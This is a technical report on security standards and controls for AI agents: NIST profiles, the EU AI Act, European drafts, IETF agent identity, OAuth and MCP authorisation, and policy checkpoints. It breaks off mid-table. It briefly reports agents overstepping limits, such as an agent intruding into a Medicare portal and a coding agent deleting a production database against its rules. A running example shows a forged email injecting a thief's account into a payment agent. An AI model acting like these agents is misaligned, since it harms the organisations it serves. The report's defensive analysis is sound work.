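*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025; NIST IR 8596, draft) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and resistance to attacks that use AI. The Framework is a voluntary list of outcomes, which include authenticating services (PR.AA-03), managing permissions under least privilege (PR.AA-05), protecting data in transit (PR.DS-02) and generating log records (PR.PS-04). These outcomes cover largely the same topics as the SP 800-53 controls, but in less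 detail, and they leave the method to the organisation.

The profile is also far from final. NIST released it as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. Megas and colleagues asked reviewers whether the draft missed significant gaps between current practice and what AI requires. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the agency held three working sessions in April and May 2026, but in mid-November it was still reviewing comments and listed no newer draft. The profile's new name follows an executive order of September 2026 that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal agencies' language.

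### The EU AI Act's duties

The AI Act's duties on cybersecurity and record-keeping apply only to high-risk systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose, whatever tools it can call. High-risk purposes include screening job applicants and assessing a person's creditworthiness, and safety components of certain regulated products are also high-risk. A recruiter's agent that ranks CVs is therefore generally high-risk, while an agent that pays suppliers' invoices generally is not. Borderline cases may depend on guidelines that the European Commission had released only in draft by June 2026, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox.

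Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers (the companies that develop a system or put their name on it) must address attacks on training data and pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, flaws in the model, and inputs designed to make the model make mistakes. The paragraph doesn't mention prompt injection, but a hidden line in a CV that tells the recruiter's agent to approve the candidate fits the description of such an input.

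The duty in Article 15(5) protects an AI system from outsiders. When OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal in Australia, the intrusion affected someone else's system, and as far as anyone has disclosed, no outsider was manipulating the agent. Article 15(5) would fit that case poorly even if the agent were high-risk and in Europe. Other duties in the Act, such as human oversight, might cover it.

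Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. Other articles require providers and the organisations using a system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 12 prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so it doesn't specify whether other systems' logs must include tool calls or the text that led to them.

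Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament adopted its position on an amendment on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk purposes such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment was adopted partly because late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to its text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

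### The European standards behind the Act

A provider can meet the Act's requirements in any way it can justify, but a harmonised standard makes this easier. When a standard is finished, the European Commission reviews it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Systems that follow the standard are then presumed to conform, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

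CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are preparing these standards together. In July 2026 they published EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, so, like the ISO certificates, it governs only how a company organises its work. The standards for Articles 15 and 12 are still drafts.

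CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supports Article 15(5). It went out for comment (the enquiry stage) on 7 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC plan to publish it in January 2027. It defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, which goes further than the provisions in ETSI's standard. But its contents list suggests an emphasis on older threats. Data poisoning and model poisoning each have separate subclauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them, while all threats to generative models share clause 10.6, which is about a page long.

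An assessor would also have to decide how to classify the forged email. The draft defines indirect prompt injection as instructions that an attacker embeds in data, but the email is mainly a false statement about a bank account. The email might instead count as data poisoning, because the draft's definition of that term covers data that a system retrieves while in use. It would then fall under the fuller set of measures.

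prEN 18282 covers only risks specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. A hijacked tool call involves both, because hostile text exploits the model, which then does damage using an ordinary access token with ordinary permissions. A provider could satisfy the AI standard and the conventional ones separately without anyone having examined how hostile text could lead the model to misuse the token.

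CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) covers logging under Article 12. The draft entered enquiry on 28 May 2026 and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027. Logs must let an authority or provider verify that a system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. If the invoice agent were in scope, its logs could pass that test, because paying invoices is its intended purpose.

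The same draft counts property damage as harm only when it can lead to injury or interference with fundamental rights, so the loss of €1,840 might not count. Its examples of events to log include sensor readings, accuracy and security status, which suit an industrial system better than an agent that reads email.

Corrections may come slowly. In October 2025 the two bodies decided to speed up delayed AI standards by skipping the final formal vote after a successful enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry will then go into the next version. If they use that procedure for prEN 18282, a 2026 comment about tool calls would not affect the first edition. The joint committee also has a lot of other work. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, it has published 18 standards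 and has 35 under development.

### Coverage clause by clause

The table compares SP 800-53, ETSI's standard and Articles 12 and 15 of the AI Act. "Explicit" means that a clause names the property, "open" means that a clause could reasonably be read to include it, and "absent" means that no clause does either. The table omits the ISO standards because their certificates concern management, AI 100-2 because it has no requirements, and the European drafts and IR 8596 because they may still change.

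| Property | SP 800-53 | ETSI EN 304 223 | AI Act, Articles 12 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller identity | Explicit: IA-9 | Open: 5.2.2-1 requires appropriate measures to secure interfaces | Absent: Article 15 protects the AI system, not the service it calls |
| Permission | Explicit: AC-3, AC-6 | Explicit: 5.1.2-6 | Open: narrow permissions could be a measure to control attacks under 15(5) |
| Integrity in transit | Explicit: SC-8 | Open: 5.2.2-1 covers data and interfaces in general | Open: 15(5), if altered messages change the system's outputs |
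| Meaning of inputs | Open: SI-10 | Open: 5.1.2-2, 5.2.1-4.1 | Open: 15(5) covers inputs designed to cause mistakes |
| Integrity of history | Open: SI-7, if the organisation lists the conversation store | Open: 5.1.2-3, if "prompts" include the history | Open: 15(5), if an outsider edits the history |
| Fit between action and task | Open: AC-4 and AC-6 could restrict some actions | Absent: 5.4.2-2 only recommends analysing logs afterwards | Absent: Article 15 sets levels for the whole system, not for each action |
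| Logging | Explicit: AU-3 | Explicit: 5.4.2-1 | Explicit: 12(1) |

Every cell marked "explicit" concerns the request or the record of it. None of the three documents explicitly covers what the inputs mean, whether the history is intact, or whether the action fits the task. In the invoice case, these properties either failed or could have failed unnoticed.

### Do technology-neutral controls already cover agents?

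A defender of these standards could reply that an open clause is not a defect. Drafters avoid naming technologies so that the text outlasts any one product, and each organisation works out how to apply it to its own systems. On this view, an agent is one more program, and companies need to apply the controls they already have. SI-10 is a good test of this argument because prompt injection is an input problem.

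The control reads "Check the validity of the following information inputs", followed by a blank for the inputs. In NIST's explanation, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Information Input Validation*, validity covers semantics and acceptable values as well as format. For invoice 4471, the company could define the acceptable value of `payee_account` as the account in the supplier's record. The check would then reject the thief's account regardless of what the model had read. Writing it would not require an understanding of language models.

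SI-10's explanatory text also fits prompt injection well. An older version in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *SI-10 Information Input Validation* warns that an attacker's input can lead a program to treat data as "control information". Tarleton State University's *SI-10* advises staff to screen inputs before passing them to interpreters, so that the content doesn't act as commands. A language model that receives an email is much like such an interpreter, so the wording of SI-10 can cover agents.

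However, an assessor has to decide whether a company has met the control, and the control's wording is little help with free text. ATO Pathways' *SI-10*, a copy of the control in a compliance database, shows that the company must itself define which inputs require checks. If it lists the fields of its payment form but omits email text, it can pass without checking any emails.

FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is stricter. It requires providers to "validate all information inputs and document any exceptions", according to Cloudaware's *SI-10 Information Input Validation (M)(H)*. Under that rule the company would have to check the emails or record that it doesn't.

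Applying SI-10, NIST's input validation control, to an agent that reads email would still require a definition of a valid email. NIST's own example is a field that accepts numbers from 1 to 100, where "387" and "abc" are invalid. An email announcing a change of bank can't be checked against a range like this, and honest suppliers send such emails too. One assessor might accept a filter for suspicious phrases, while another might require that no text from an email can determine where money goes. Both would be applying SI-10, so the same agent could pass with one and fail with the other.

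SI-10(6), the enhancement on injection, requires organisations to prevent injections of untrusted data. NIST suggests using parameterised interfaces, but David C pointed out that these have no equivalent inside a language model.

Assessors would also need a common test. When a tester enters 387 in the number field, a correct program rejects it every time. An agent's response to the same input can vary, and in CAISI's hijacking test, an assessor who used only the ready-made attacks would have greatly overestimated the agent's resistance to attack. A usable test would have to specify which attacks to try, how many attempts to allow and what success rate is too high, and SI-10 specifies none of these.

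NIST's plans support the case for more specific text. Megas and colleagues describe the planned overlays for SP 800-53 as a way to help organisations "customize and prioritize" controls for AI systems, which would be unnecessary if the general wording were enough. The overlays keep the existing catalogue as their base, and the invoice example supports that choice. SI-10 already gives the company a good way to check the account number by comparing it with a record. But the company and its assessor would have to agree on what to check for in the email before they could check it.

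## How can a service know which agent is calling and on whose authority?

NIST's control IA-9 lets each organisation decide how its services prove their identity. The Internet-Draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes a method for agents, built from identity and permission standards that companies already use for other software.

The first version of the draft, from March 2026, proposed "a model" and had authors from four companies. Engineers from OpenAI and Okta then joined, and the June version proposed "best practices". Checks on the agent's software, a separate topic in the authors' early slides, became part of issuing credentials. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group adopted the July version and now develops it as `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`.

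### Identifier, credential and proof

The July version treats an agent as a workload (a piece of running software) rather than a new kind of user. It describes a stack of layers, each relying on the ones below it.

The lowest layer is the identifier. Each agent has exactly one, and it stays the same for as long as the agent keeps that identity. The accounts-payable agent's identifier could be `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent`, which follows SPIFFE, an established framework for naming software. In this address, `example.com` names the trust domain, in this case the company's own systems, and the path after it names the agent.

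Anyone can copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential, which ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The agent's program holds the private half of the key, and a service can check that it does. Every credential must have an expiry time, and the draft recommends a short lifetime so that a stolen one soon stops working.

Provisioning means issuing and renewing credentials while the agent runs. Before issuing a credential, the company's identity system can examine evidence about the agent's software, its configuration and the machine it runs on. This check could reveal that an intruder had replaced the agent's program, but it would not reveal the forged email about invoice 4471, because the email changes only what the model reads.

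The agent can use its credential to authenticate itself to a service, usually through mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates as they open an encrypted connection. But many companies route traffic through a gateway that ends one connection and opens another, so the service receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. The draft suggests attaching proof to each request in these cases. One option is a workload proof token, a short-lived signed statement tied to that request. Another is an HTTP message signature, which covers parts of the request, including a digest of its body. Like SC-8, NIST's control for data in transit, the signature would have protected the thief's account number from alteration.

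Several of these parts are unfinished. *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* shows that the specifications for the identifier, the credential and the proof token were all still drafts in April 2026, although the WIMSE working group had planned to submit its token format by March 2025. The signature specification was in the group's last round of comments around the start of September, according to the IETF mailing-list archive (2026).

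Yaron Sheffer, who co-wrote some of those specifications, reviewed the agent draft in June 2026. Bu (2026), a reply on the WIMSE mailing list, quotes the review in full. Sheffer supported the work but argued that it suits companies that write and run their own agents better than those that rent them, because a customer may have little ability to inspect a vendor's agent or to issue and withdraw its credentials. He also asked for a step that removes credentials when an agent is retired but keeps its identifier on record for investigations. The July version still describes only how credentials are first issued and renewed.

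*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual draft by an Anthropic engineer, addresses part of the rental problem. The platform that hosts a customer's agents gives each agent an identifier that it never reassigns, and signs a statement identifying the agent. A service's authorisation system decides once whether to trust the platform's signatures for that customer, but it still has to rely on the platform to keep the agents apart.

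### What the clerk consents to

Authentication establishes that the caller is the invoice agent. The draft relies on OAuth 2.0 to establish the agent's authority. OAuth is a framework that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without giving it their password, as when someone allows an app to use their calendar.

In the invoice example, the clerk connects the agent to the payments service. The agent's program opens the clerk's browser at an authorisation server, which issues tokens for that service. The clerk signs in there, preferably with a passkey, and sees that the agent is requesting permission to create payments. If the clerk approves, the server sends the program a one-time code through the browser. The program then contacts the server directly, authenticates with its own credential, and exchanges the code for an access token.

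The draft permits tokens that only the authorisation server can interpret, but many are signed records that a service can read for itself. The contents of this one might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "client_id": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent",
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1794826200
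}
```

The `client_id` identifies the agent and `sub` the person it acts for. `aud` identifies the service that may accept the token, and `scope` specifies what the agent may do there. `iss` identifies the authorisation server that issued the token, which expires at 10:50 on the morning of the payment. Kasselman and colleagues require the service to use both the agent's and the person's identities in its decision, so it could refuse a payment if either the agent or the clerk lacked permission.

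An agent that runs overnight without a user can obtain a token on its own behalf. The service then knows which agent is calling, but there is no user whose permissions it can check or whom it can ask for approval.

The clerk approved a type of action, perhaps weeks before invoice 4471 arrived. This token doesn't refer to that invoice and would work for every payment the agent made before the token expired.

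### A token for one payment

The draft reduces this risk with a transaction token, which the payments service obtains after it accepts the call. Such a service may consist of several programs, for example one that checks the balance and another that sends the order to the bank. If they all passed the access token along, an intruder who found it in a log could order a different payment. The service therefore exchanges it for a narrower token, shown here in simplified form:

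```json
{
  "txn": "pay-4471-01",
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "aud": "payments.example.com",
  "tctx": {
    "amount": "1840.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "payee_account": "NL00EXMP0000007716"
  },
  "exp": 1794825757
}
```

This token is valid only for this payment, expires 30 seconds after the call, and can't serve as an access token. The programs behind the service must refuse it if the amount or the payee has changed. The table lists the misuses that the two tokens prevent.

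| Attempted misuse | What stops it |
|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen access token to read the company's mailbox | The audience: the mailbox service accepts only tokens issued for itself |
| The agent tries to delete a supplier's record | The scope, which covers only creating payments |
| A thief uses the stolen token the next day | The expiry time |
| A thief uses it at the payments service within minutes | Neither token; the service must also demand proof that the caller holds the agent's private key |
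| An intruder inside the payments service raises the amount to €18,400 | The transaction token |
| The agent orders a payment to the thief's account | Neither token |

In the last case, the transaction token names the thief's account because the agent's call did. The server that issues the token can verify that the agent made the call, that the clerk had delegated authority to the agent, and that the call named the account ending in 7716. The token then protects that account number from alteration, even though it is the thief's. To refuse this payment, the service would need another source for the supplier's account number, such as the company's records.

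### When one agent calls another

The accounts-payable agent might hand the payment to a treasury agent, which then calls the bank. The token the treasury agent receives names that agent as its audience, so the bank should refuse it. Under the draft, the treasury agent can exchange this token at an authorisation server for one that names the bank as its audience and still records the clerk as the user. RFC 8693, the standard for this exchange, also defines a field for the party now acting for the user, with earlier parties nested inside it.

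The bank will probably have its own authorisation server, which has no record of the company's clerks. In that case, the agent asks the company's server for a signed grant addressed to the bank's server and exchanges it there for an access token. The two servers must already trust each other. Companies can use a version of this for office software. MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization, released on 18 June 2026, lets an employer's login system grant access to every server it has approved, according to *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026).

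Limits on authority can get lost along the chain. In his review, Sheffer noted that the draft lets a service turn an access token into a transaction token and then into another access token. Transaction tokens have no standard scope field, he wrote, so it is unclear how the last token inherits the limits of the first. In September 2026, Rafael Asor announced on the WIMSE list an individual draft about verifiable "attenuated" delegation, in which an agent can pass on all or part of its authority, but no more.

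Attenuation would limit the damage a compromised treasury agent could do, but it would not help with invoice 4471, because the agents would pass the thief's account number down the chain in a properly delegated request. Each additional agent also makes the mistake harder to find, because the bank receives neither the email nor the conversation in which the first agent read it.

### Keys, forwarded tokens and on-screen approval

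The draft by Kasselman and colleagues advises against two common shortcuts. The first is the static API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request. If ten of the company's agents share a key, the payments service can't tell them apart, and anyone who copies the key can use it until someone replaces it. The second is a tool forwarding the access token it receives to the services behind it. If a payments tool forwards the clerk's token to a currency converter, the converter's operator can order payments in the clerk's name. The draft calls both practices antipatterns, which is weaker than formally prohibiting them.

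It uses the formal "MUST NOT" for the rule that keeps credentials away from the model. Sheffer had asked for this rule in his June review. Bu suggested implementing it with a separate component that holds the keys, receives a narrow request from the model's side, and can refuse it. This component could also check the account number against the supplier's record before using the token. A program that only hides the token from the model would attach it to any call.

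Many agents pause and show the user a box with an "approve" button. The draft also forbids an agent from treating a click on that button as sufficient authorisation, because the decision belongs to the authorisation server. The agent's program draws the box and reports the click, so a faulty or compromised program could show one payment and send another, or report a click that never happened. The draft recommends that the authorisation server contact the user directly, for instance by sending a notification to the clerk's phone.

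This would give the payments service good evidence that the clerk approved, but the clerk might still not notice that something was wrong. A message reading "Pay €1,840.00 to account ending 7716?" is accurate, but few clerks know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. A warning that the account differs from the one used for earlier invoices would be more useful, but the server could add it only if it had the payment history. The draft also says that the notification protocol it cites works well for requests the agent starts but poorly when a need for confirmation arises partway through a task.

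### Authorisation in MCP

Most developers will meet these ideas through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its *Authorization* specification (2026), part of the 28 July revision, makes authorisation optional. Programs that support authorisation over the web should follow the specification, while those that connect to a tool on the same machine should take credentials from their local environment instead.

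When an agent's program calls a protected MCP server without a token, the server rejects the call and points to a public description of itself, which lists the authorisation servers it trusts. The program fetches an authorisation server's details, sends the user there, and retries the call with the token it receives. Every token request must name the MCP server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. MCP also formally prohibits servers from passing on tokens they receive, which the IETF draft calls an antipattern.

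An agent may deal with dozens of authorisation servers, and a malicious one could try to obtain an authorisation code that another had issued. The agent therefore records which server it chose and checks that the reply names the same issuer. If the names differ, it must not send the code anywhere. For now, servers are only advised to include the issuer's name, but a later revision will probably require it.

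The specification also lets a server ask for more permission during a task, and the permission it asks for can depend on the arguments of the call. For invoice 4471, a payments server could compare the account with its list of known payees and answer:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="payments:create payments:new-payee",
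                         resource_metadata="https://payments.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The scope names are invented, but the mechanism is in the specification. The agent's program would have to request a new token, and the authorisation server could prompt the clerk about the new payee. This is the closest MCP's rules come to stopping the fraud, and it works because the server can check its own list.

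The same mechanism gradually weakens the protection. When a program requests additional permission, it also requests the permissions it already has so that it doesn't lose them. Once the clerk had approved one new payee, the agent would hold `payments:new-payee` until the token expired, and a second forged invoice during that time would not prompt the clerk for approval. A careful operator would make that permission expire after a minute or two.

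The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, wrote in September 2026 that the July changes introduce no fundamentally new authorisation concepts. *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, a post from the security vendor Tigera, points out that an MCP token still identifies the application that holds it, so 200 agents in one application look like a single caller. The IETF draft would give each agent its own identifier, but MCP doesn't require that. A payments service that follows all of MCP's rules may therefore know which product called it and for which user, but not which agent.

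### How many servers use OAuth

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) gives a widely repeated estimate that 53% of about 5,200 MCP servers use static keys and 8.5% use OAuth. Astrix, which published the report that October, sells software for managing such credentials.

The Astrix team collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub, favouring popular ones, and had a language model classify the credentials mentioned in each README, the page on which developers explain how to install their software. About 30% of the repositories were not real MCP servers, so the percentages appear to describe some 3,600 servers. In another 26.4% of cases, the model could not identify the kind of credential the server used. Among servers with an identifiable credential type, about 86% used static keys and 14% used OAuth.

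Skverer does not report that the team ran the servers or checked the model's answers against the code. The sample also contains only open-source projects, and a bank or a large software company that offers a hosted MCP server may not publish its code.

The figures are also a poor measure of how many servers follow MCP's authorisation rules. Those rules govern how an agent's program gets access to an MCP server, whereas a README usually describes the credential that the MCP server needs for the service behind it, such as GitHub or a database. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, which are settings on the machine where the server runs. Under the MCP specification, programs should get credentials this way when the server is on the user's own machine, so a developer can follow MCP exactly and still count as insecure in the Astrix study.

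Developers can't always use OAuth. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many MCP tools ask for API keys because the services behind them don't support it. The company found official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab that took credentials from configuration files or command lines. Adoption of the new specifications will therefore depend partly on the owners of older services, who may have no interest in agents.

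### From "pay invoice 4471" to a permission

OAuth can enforce a permission only after someone has defined it. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" and note that it is usually expressed in natural language. They expect a planning step to turn the mission into specific permissions before the agent asks for access. Their draft leaves that step out of scope, along with the format of the company's policy (the rules that decide which requests to grant).

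A good translation of the clerk's request would permit one payment of €1,840 to the account in the supplier's record. A program could produce it from the invoice number if the company's records were in order. If the model writes the translation after reading the mailbox, it may request permission to pay the account ending in 7716, and every later check will enforce that mistake. The result therefore depends on when the planning step happens and what text the model has received by then.

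*Least-Privilege MCP Tool Calls*, a blog post, describes an agent that prepares papers for a company's audit committee. It must query a finance system, create a document and notify the reviewers, and each of the three systems has its own authorisation server. The user approved the task as a whole, but that approval usually exists only inside the agent's application, so none of the three servers can check a call against it. A companion post, *Least-Privilege MCP Tool Calls Need a Mission*, adds that narrower tokens and stricter checks on each call would not fix this, because neither contains a description of what the user approved.

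### Existing protocols or new ones

Kasselman and colleagues argue for combining existing standards because many teams are inventing agent security separately, which repeats work that others finished years ago and could lead to incompatible systems. Attackers and researchers have also studied OAuth for more than a decade, so its known weaknesses have published remedies, while those of a new protocol would have to be discovered in use.

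NIST may take the same approach. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026. The centre normally demonstrates how existing standards and commercial products can work together. Its concept papers propose projects and invite comments, but do not set requirements.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), engineers at China Mobile, Huawei and the Chinese internet registry CNNIC, disagree. Their individual draft, *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, finds "fundamental mismatches" between OAuth 2.0 and the ways people use agents. One example, from the blog post *OAuth for Open World Ecosystems*, is that OAuth deployments have generally assumed that programs and services know of each other in advance, whereas an agent may discover a service in the middle of a task. Another blog post, *Mission Bound OAuth*,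 points out that an OAuth token represents permission at one moment, while an agent may work for days, pause for approval and give parts of the job to other programs.

MCP's discovery steps, which use existing OAuth extensions, already answer much of the complaint about unknown services. The complaint about long tasks is harder to dismiss, since no field in the tokens above records what the clerk wanted. But even *Mission Bound OAuth* proposes adding such a record to OAuth rather than replacing OAuth, and in March the IETF draft raised the possibility of filling gaps in existing standards. So the two sides disagree more about how much to add to OAuth than about whether to keep it.

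By September 2026, engineers on the WIMSE and OAuth mailing lists had begun to discuss one addition, a way to bind an authorised call to its exact arguments. For the accounts-payable agent, this would fix the payee at the moment of authorisation. That would stop the fraud if the payee came from the supplier's record, but if it came from the thief's email, the binding would fix the thief as the payee.

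## How can each tool call be checked before it runs?

The payments service can use a valid token to confirm which agent is calling and what kind of action the clerk allowed, but not whether this particular payment is right. That requires a separate check before the money moves. Security engineers use the term "policy enforcement point" for the place where software stops, allows or changes a request according to a written rule.

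### A checkpoint outside the model

An enforcement point is only useful if every call passes through it. If the accounts-payable agent can also run shell commands, it could use one to order a payment, and an enforcement point that inspects only MCP calls would miss it. Web searches that Anthropic runs on its own servers also bypass a customer's enforcement point.

The check also has to be outside the model's control. A company can write "never pay an account that is not in our records" into the agent's standing instructions, but according to a Microsoft blog post on agent controls, the model reads that rule in the same input as retrieved documents and text an attacker may have written. The model may also break the rule without any attacker. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that a coding agent at PocketOS deleted a production database in nine seconds, although it could list the safety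 rules it had broken.

The checkpoint then returns a verdict, which may be as simple as "allow" or "deny", and the program around the model has to enforce it. Designers often use separate components for the decision and the enforcement. A "deny" verdict has no effect if the program records it but sends the payment anyway.

Resilient Cyber also cites research in which agents followed policy 48% of the time without an outside monitor and 93% of the time with one. The size of the gain is uncertain because the newsletter also reports no violations in the monitored runs, without explaining how that fits with 93% compliance, and because its writer helps lead one of the specifications described below.

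### A policy for invoice 4471

The policy below is invented and uses simplified notation. The program applies the rules in order and stops at the first one that matches.

```yaml
tool: create_payment
on_error: deny
rules:
  - if: supplier is not on the approved list
    then: deny
  - if: amount or currency differs from the invoice on file
    then: deny
  - if: payee_account differs from the supplier's record
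    then: hold for approval
  - otherwise: allow
```

The agent's call would pay €1,840 to the account ending in 7716. The checkpoint looks up invoice 4471 in the accounting system. The supplier is approved and the amount and currency match, so the first two rules don't apply. The supplier's record lists the account ending in 0932, so the third rule applies and the checkpoint holds the payment for approval. The approver should see both account numbers and call the supplier on a number already on file, because a number in the forged email may be the thief's.

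Because these rules compare the call with company records, they would also catch an insider who changed 0932 to 7716 in the stored conversation. They would fail if the thief first persuaded someone to update the supplier's record. The `on_error` line applies when the accounting system is down. Without it, a programmer might let payments through during an outage, and an attacker could then try to cause one.

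The policy also has a gap because it checks each call separately. If the model repeated a correct payment ten times, all ten would pass. A rule that refuses invoices already marked as paid would fix this, provided the accounting system updates between calls. Other harmful sequences leave no such mark in a company's records. An agent may have permission to read customer files and send email, but reading the files and then emailing a stranger could leak customer data. To block that email, the checkpoint needs a record of what the agent did earlier in the session.

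### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard, launched on 27 May 2026, defines a common connection between agents and the software that checks them, so that companies don't have to rewrite their checks for each agent product they use or switch to. Despite its name, it is an industry specification. Its co-creator Michael Bargury is the chief technology officer of Zenity, a company that sells agent security. OWASP (2026), a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, announced on 1 September that the standard had been donated to its GenAI Security Project.

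The standard checks each tool call through a hook, a point where the agent's program pauses and passes the pending action to a separate program, called a Guardian Agent, which returns a verdict. Hooks also fire when the agent receives input, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. The launch announcement lists three verdicts: allow, deny and modify. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) adds two more, asking someone and deferring the action. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, contributed to the standard and is building it into its products.

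OWASP's *Supported hooks* documents a similar interface under the name AOS, with sample messages. In that format, the forged payment would look roughly like this before it ran, with identifiers shortened and some context omitted:

```json
{
  "method": "steps/toolCallRequest",
  "params": {
    "toolCallRequest": {
      "toolId": "create_payment",
      "inputs": [
        { "name": "invoice", "value": "4471" },
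        { "name": "amount", "value": "1840.00" },
        { "name": "payee_account", "value": "NL00EXMP0000007716" }
      ]
    },
    "reasoning": "The supplier has announced a new bank account.",
    "context": { "session": { "id": "s-88" }, "turnId": "t-3" }
  }
}
```

The checker receives the account number and can compare it with the supplier's record. It also receives the agent's stated reason, which it should not rely on, since a model misled by the email will give a reason based on it. AOS has another hook that fires after a tool returns its result but before the agent processes it. A checker could use that hook to withhold the email from the agent. A third hook fires when the agent loads stored memory, such as conversation history, into its context.

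The Agent Control Standard has two other parts. Its tracing rules describe how to report an agent's actions in log formats that security teams already use. Its inventory, the Agent Bill of Materials, extends the component lists that software suppliers publish. According to Fogel, it tracks an agent's models, MCP servers, tools, memory stores and knowledge sources as they change while the agent runs. A company could use the inventory to notice that a payments connector had changed since approval, as happens in a rug pull. This would work only if the inventory recorded enough detail about each tool to reveal the change. Names and version numbers alone would not reveal a new description published under an old version number.

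Much of this was planned but not yet implemented at launch. A README in a copy of the Agent Control Standard repository, which may predate the launch, lists the following stages.

| Version | Contents on the roadmap |
|---|---|
| 0.1, public preview | Definitions and message formats for hooks; definitions for tracing; requirements for the inventory |
| 1 | Working agent instrumentation and a sample Guardian Agent |
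| 2 | Requirements for three existing component-list formats, and software that converts the inventory into them |
| 3 | Extensions to MCP and to the agent-to-agent protocol A2A so that they support "deny" and "modify" |

The launch announcement describes the component-list formats as part of the standard and mentions reference implementations, so some of this work may be further along than the roadmap shows. It also lists work in progress on agent identity and coding agents.

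Fogel writes that a simple deployment can implement only a small mandatory core. The inventory, the tracking of data origins, and certain signatures are optional profiles. A customer told that a product supports the standard would still have to ask which profiles it implements.

### Microsoft's specification with the same initials

Microsoft has published a separate specification, the Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS. Much of it deals with how to write the rules so that they work in any agent, since hooks don't define this.

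Its main document is a manifest, a file that lists which policy to apply at each point in the agent's loop. The eight possible points include just before the model receives its context, just before a tool runs and just after the tool returns. In Microsoft's example, a manifest blocks an email agent from writing to outsiders, and programs written in two different languages load the same file and produce the same result. Companies write their own policies in Rego or Cedar, two existing languages for access rules.

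The documentation for Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* project lists five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate to an approver, and transform, which replaces the content with a safer version. If the decision software fails, the verdict is "deny". The project is in public preview, and its details may change before general release. Microsoft distributes it with its Agent Governance Toolkit.

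The decision software keeps no memory between calls, so the host (the program that runs the agent) has to send a complete snapshot each time, including any earlier actions the policy needs. This makes decisions easy to reproduce, because the same manifest and snapshot give the same verdict as long as any outside classifiers also return the same results. But an incomplete snapshot can lead to the wrong verdict. If the host leaves out the fact that the agent read customer files five minutes ago, the software will allow the agent to send the email. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* explains that the host also enforces the verdict. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, developers build a small enforcement point of this kind around an email tool.

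### Autonomous Action Runtime Management

In February, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposed what a product must do to count as runtime protection for agents. A buyer would ask about this, but neither of the two specifications above started from that question. The software company Vanta later donated the AARM specification to the CSAI Foundation, part of the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, which adopted it on 29 April, according to Resilient Cyber.

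Errico assumes that an attacker may already have misled the model and the program that runs it, so security has to be enforced where a decision becomes an action on another system. He sorts actions by how much context is needed to judge them. Some are always forbidden, such as deleting the production database. Others are normally allowed but become suspicious in context. For example, one sample policy blocks an email if the recipient is outside the company and the agent has already read personal data in the same session. A rule that checked each call separately would miss that combination.

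Context can also justify an action that the system would normally refuse, such as deleting records when the user has asked the agent to clean up test data. When the system doesn't have enough information to decide, it can defer the action until more arrives, or step it up, which means a person must approve it. The five possible decisions are therefore allow, deny, modify, defer and step up.

AARM has six mandatory requirements. A product that meets only some of them may claim partial conformance but may not call itself "AARM-compliant".

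| Requirement | What the product must do |
|---|---|
| R1, interception | Stop actions before they have any effect, and have no mode that skips the policy when something fails |
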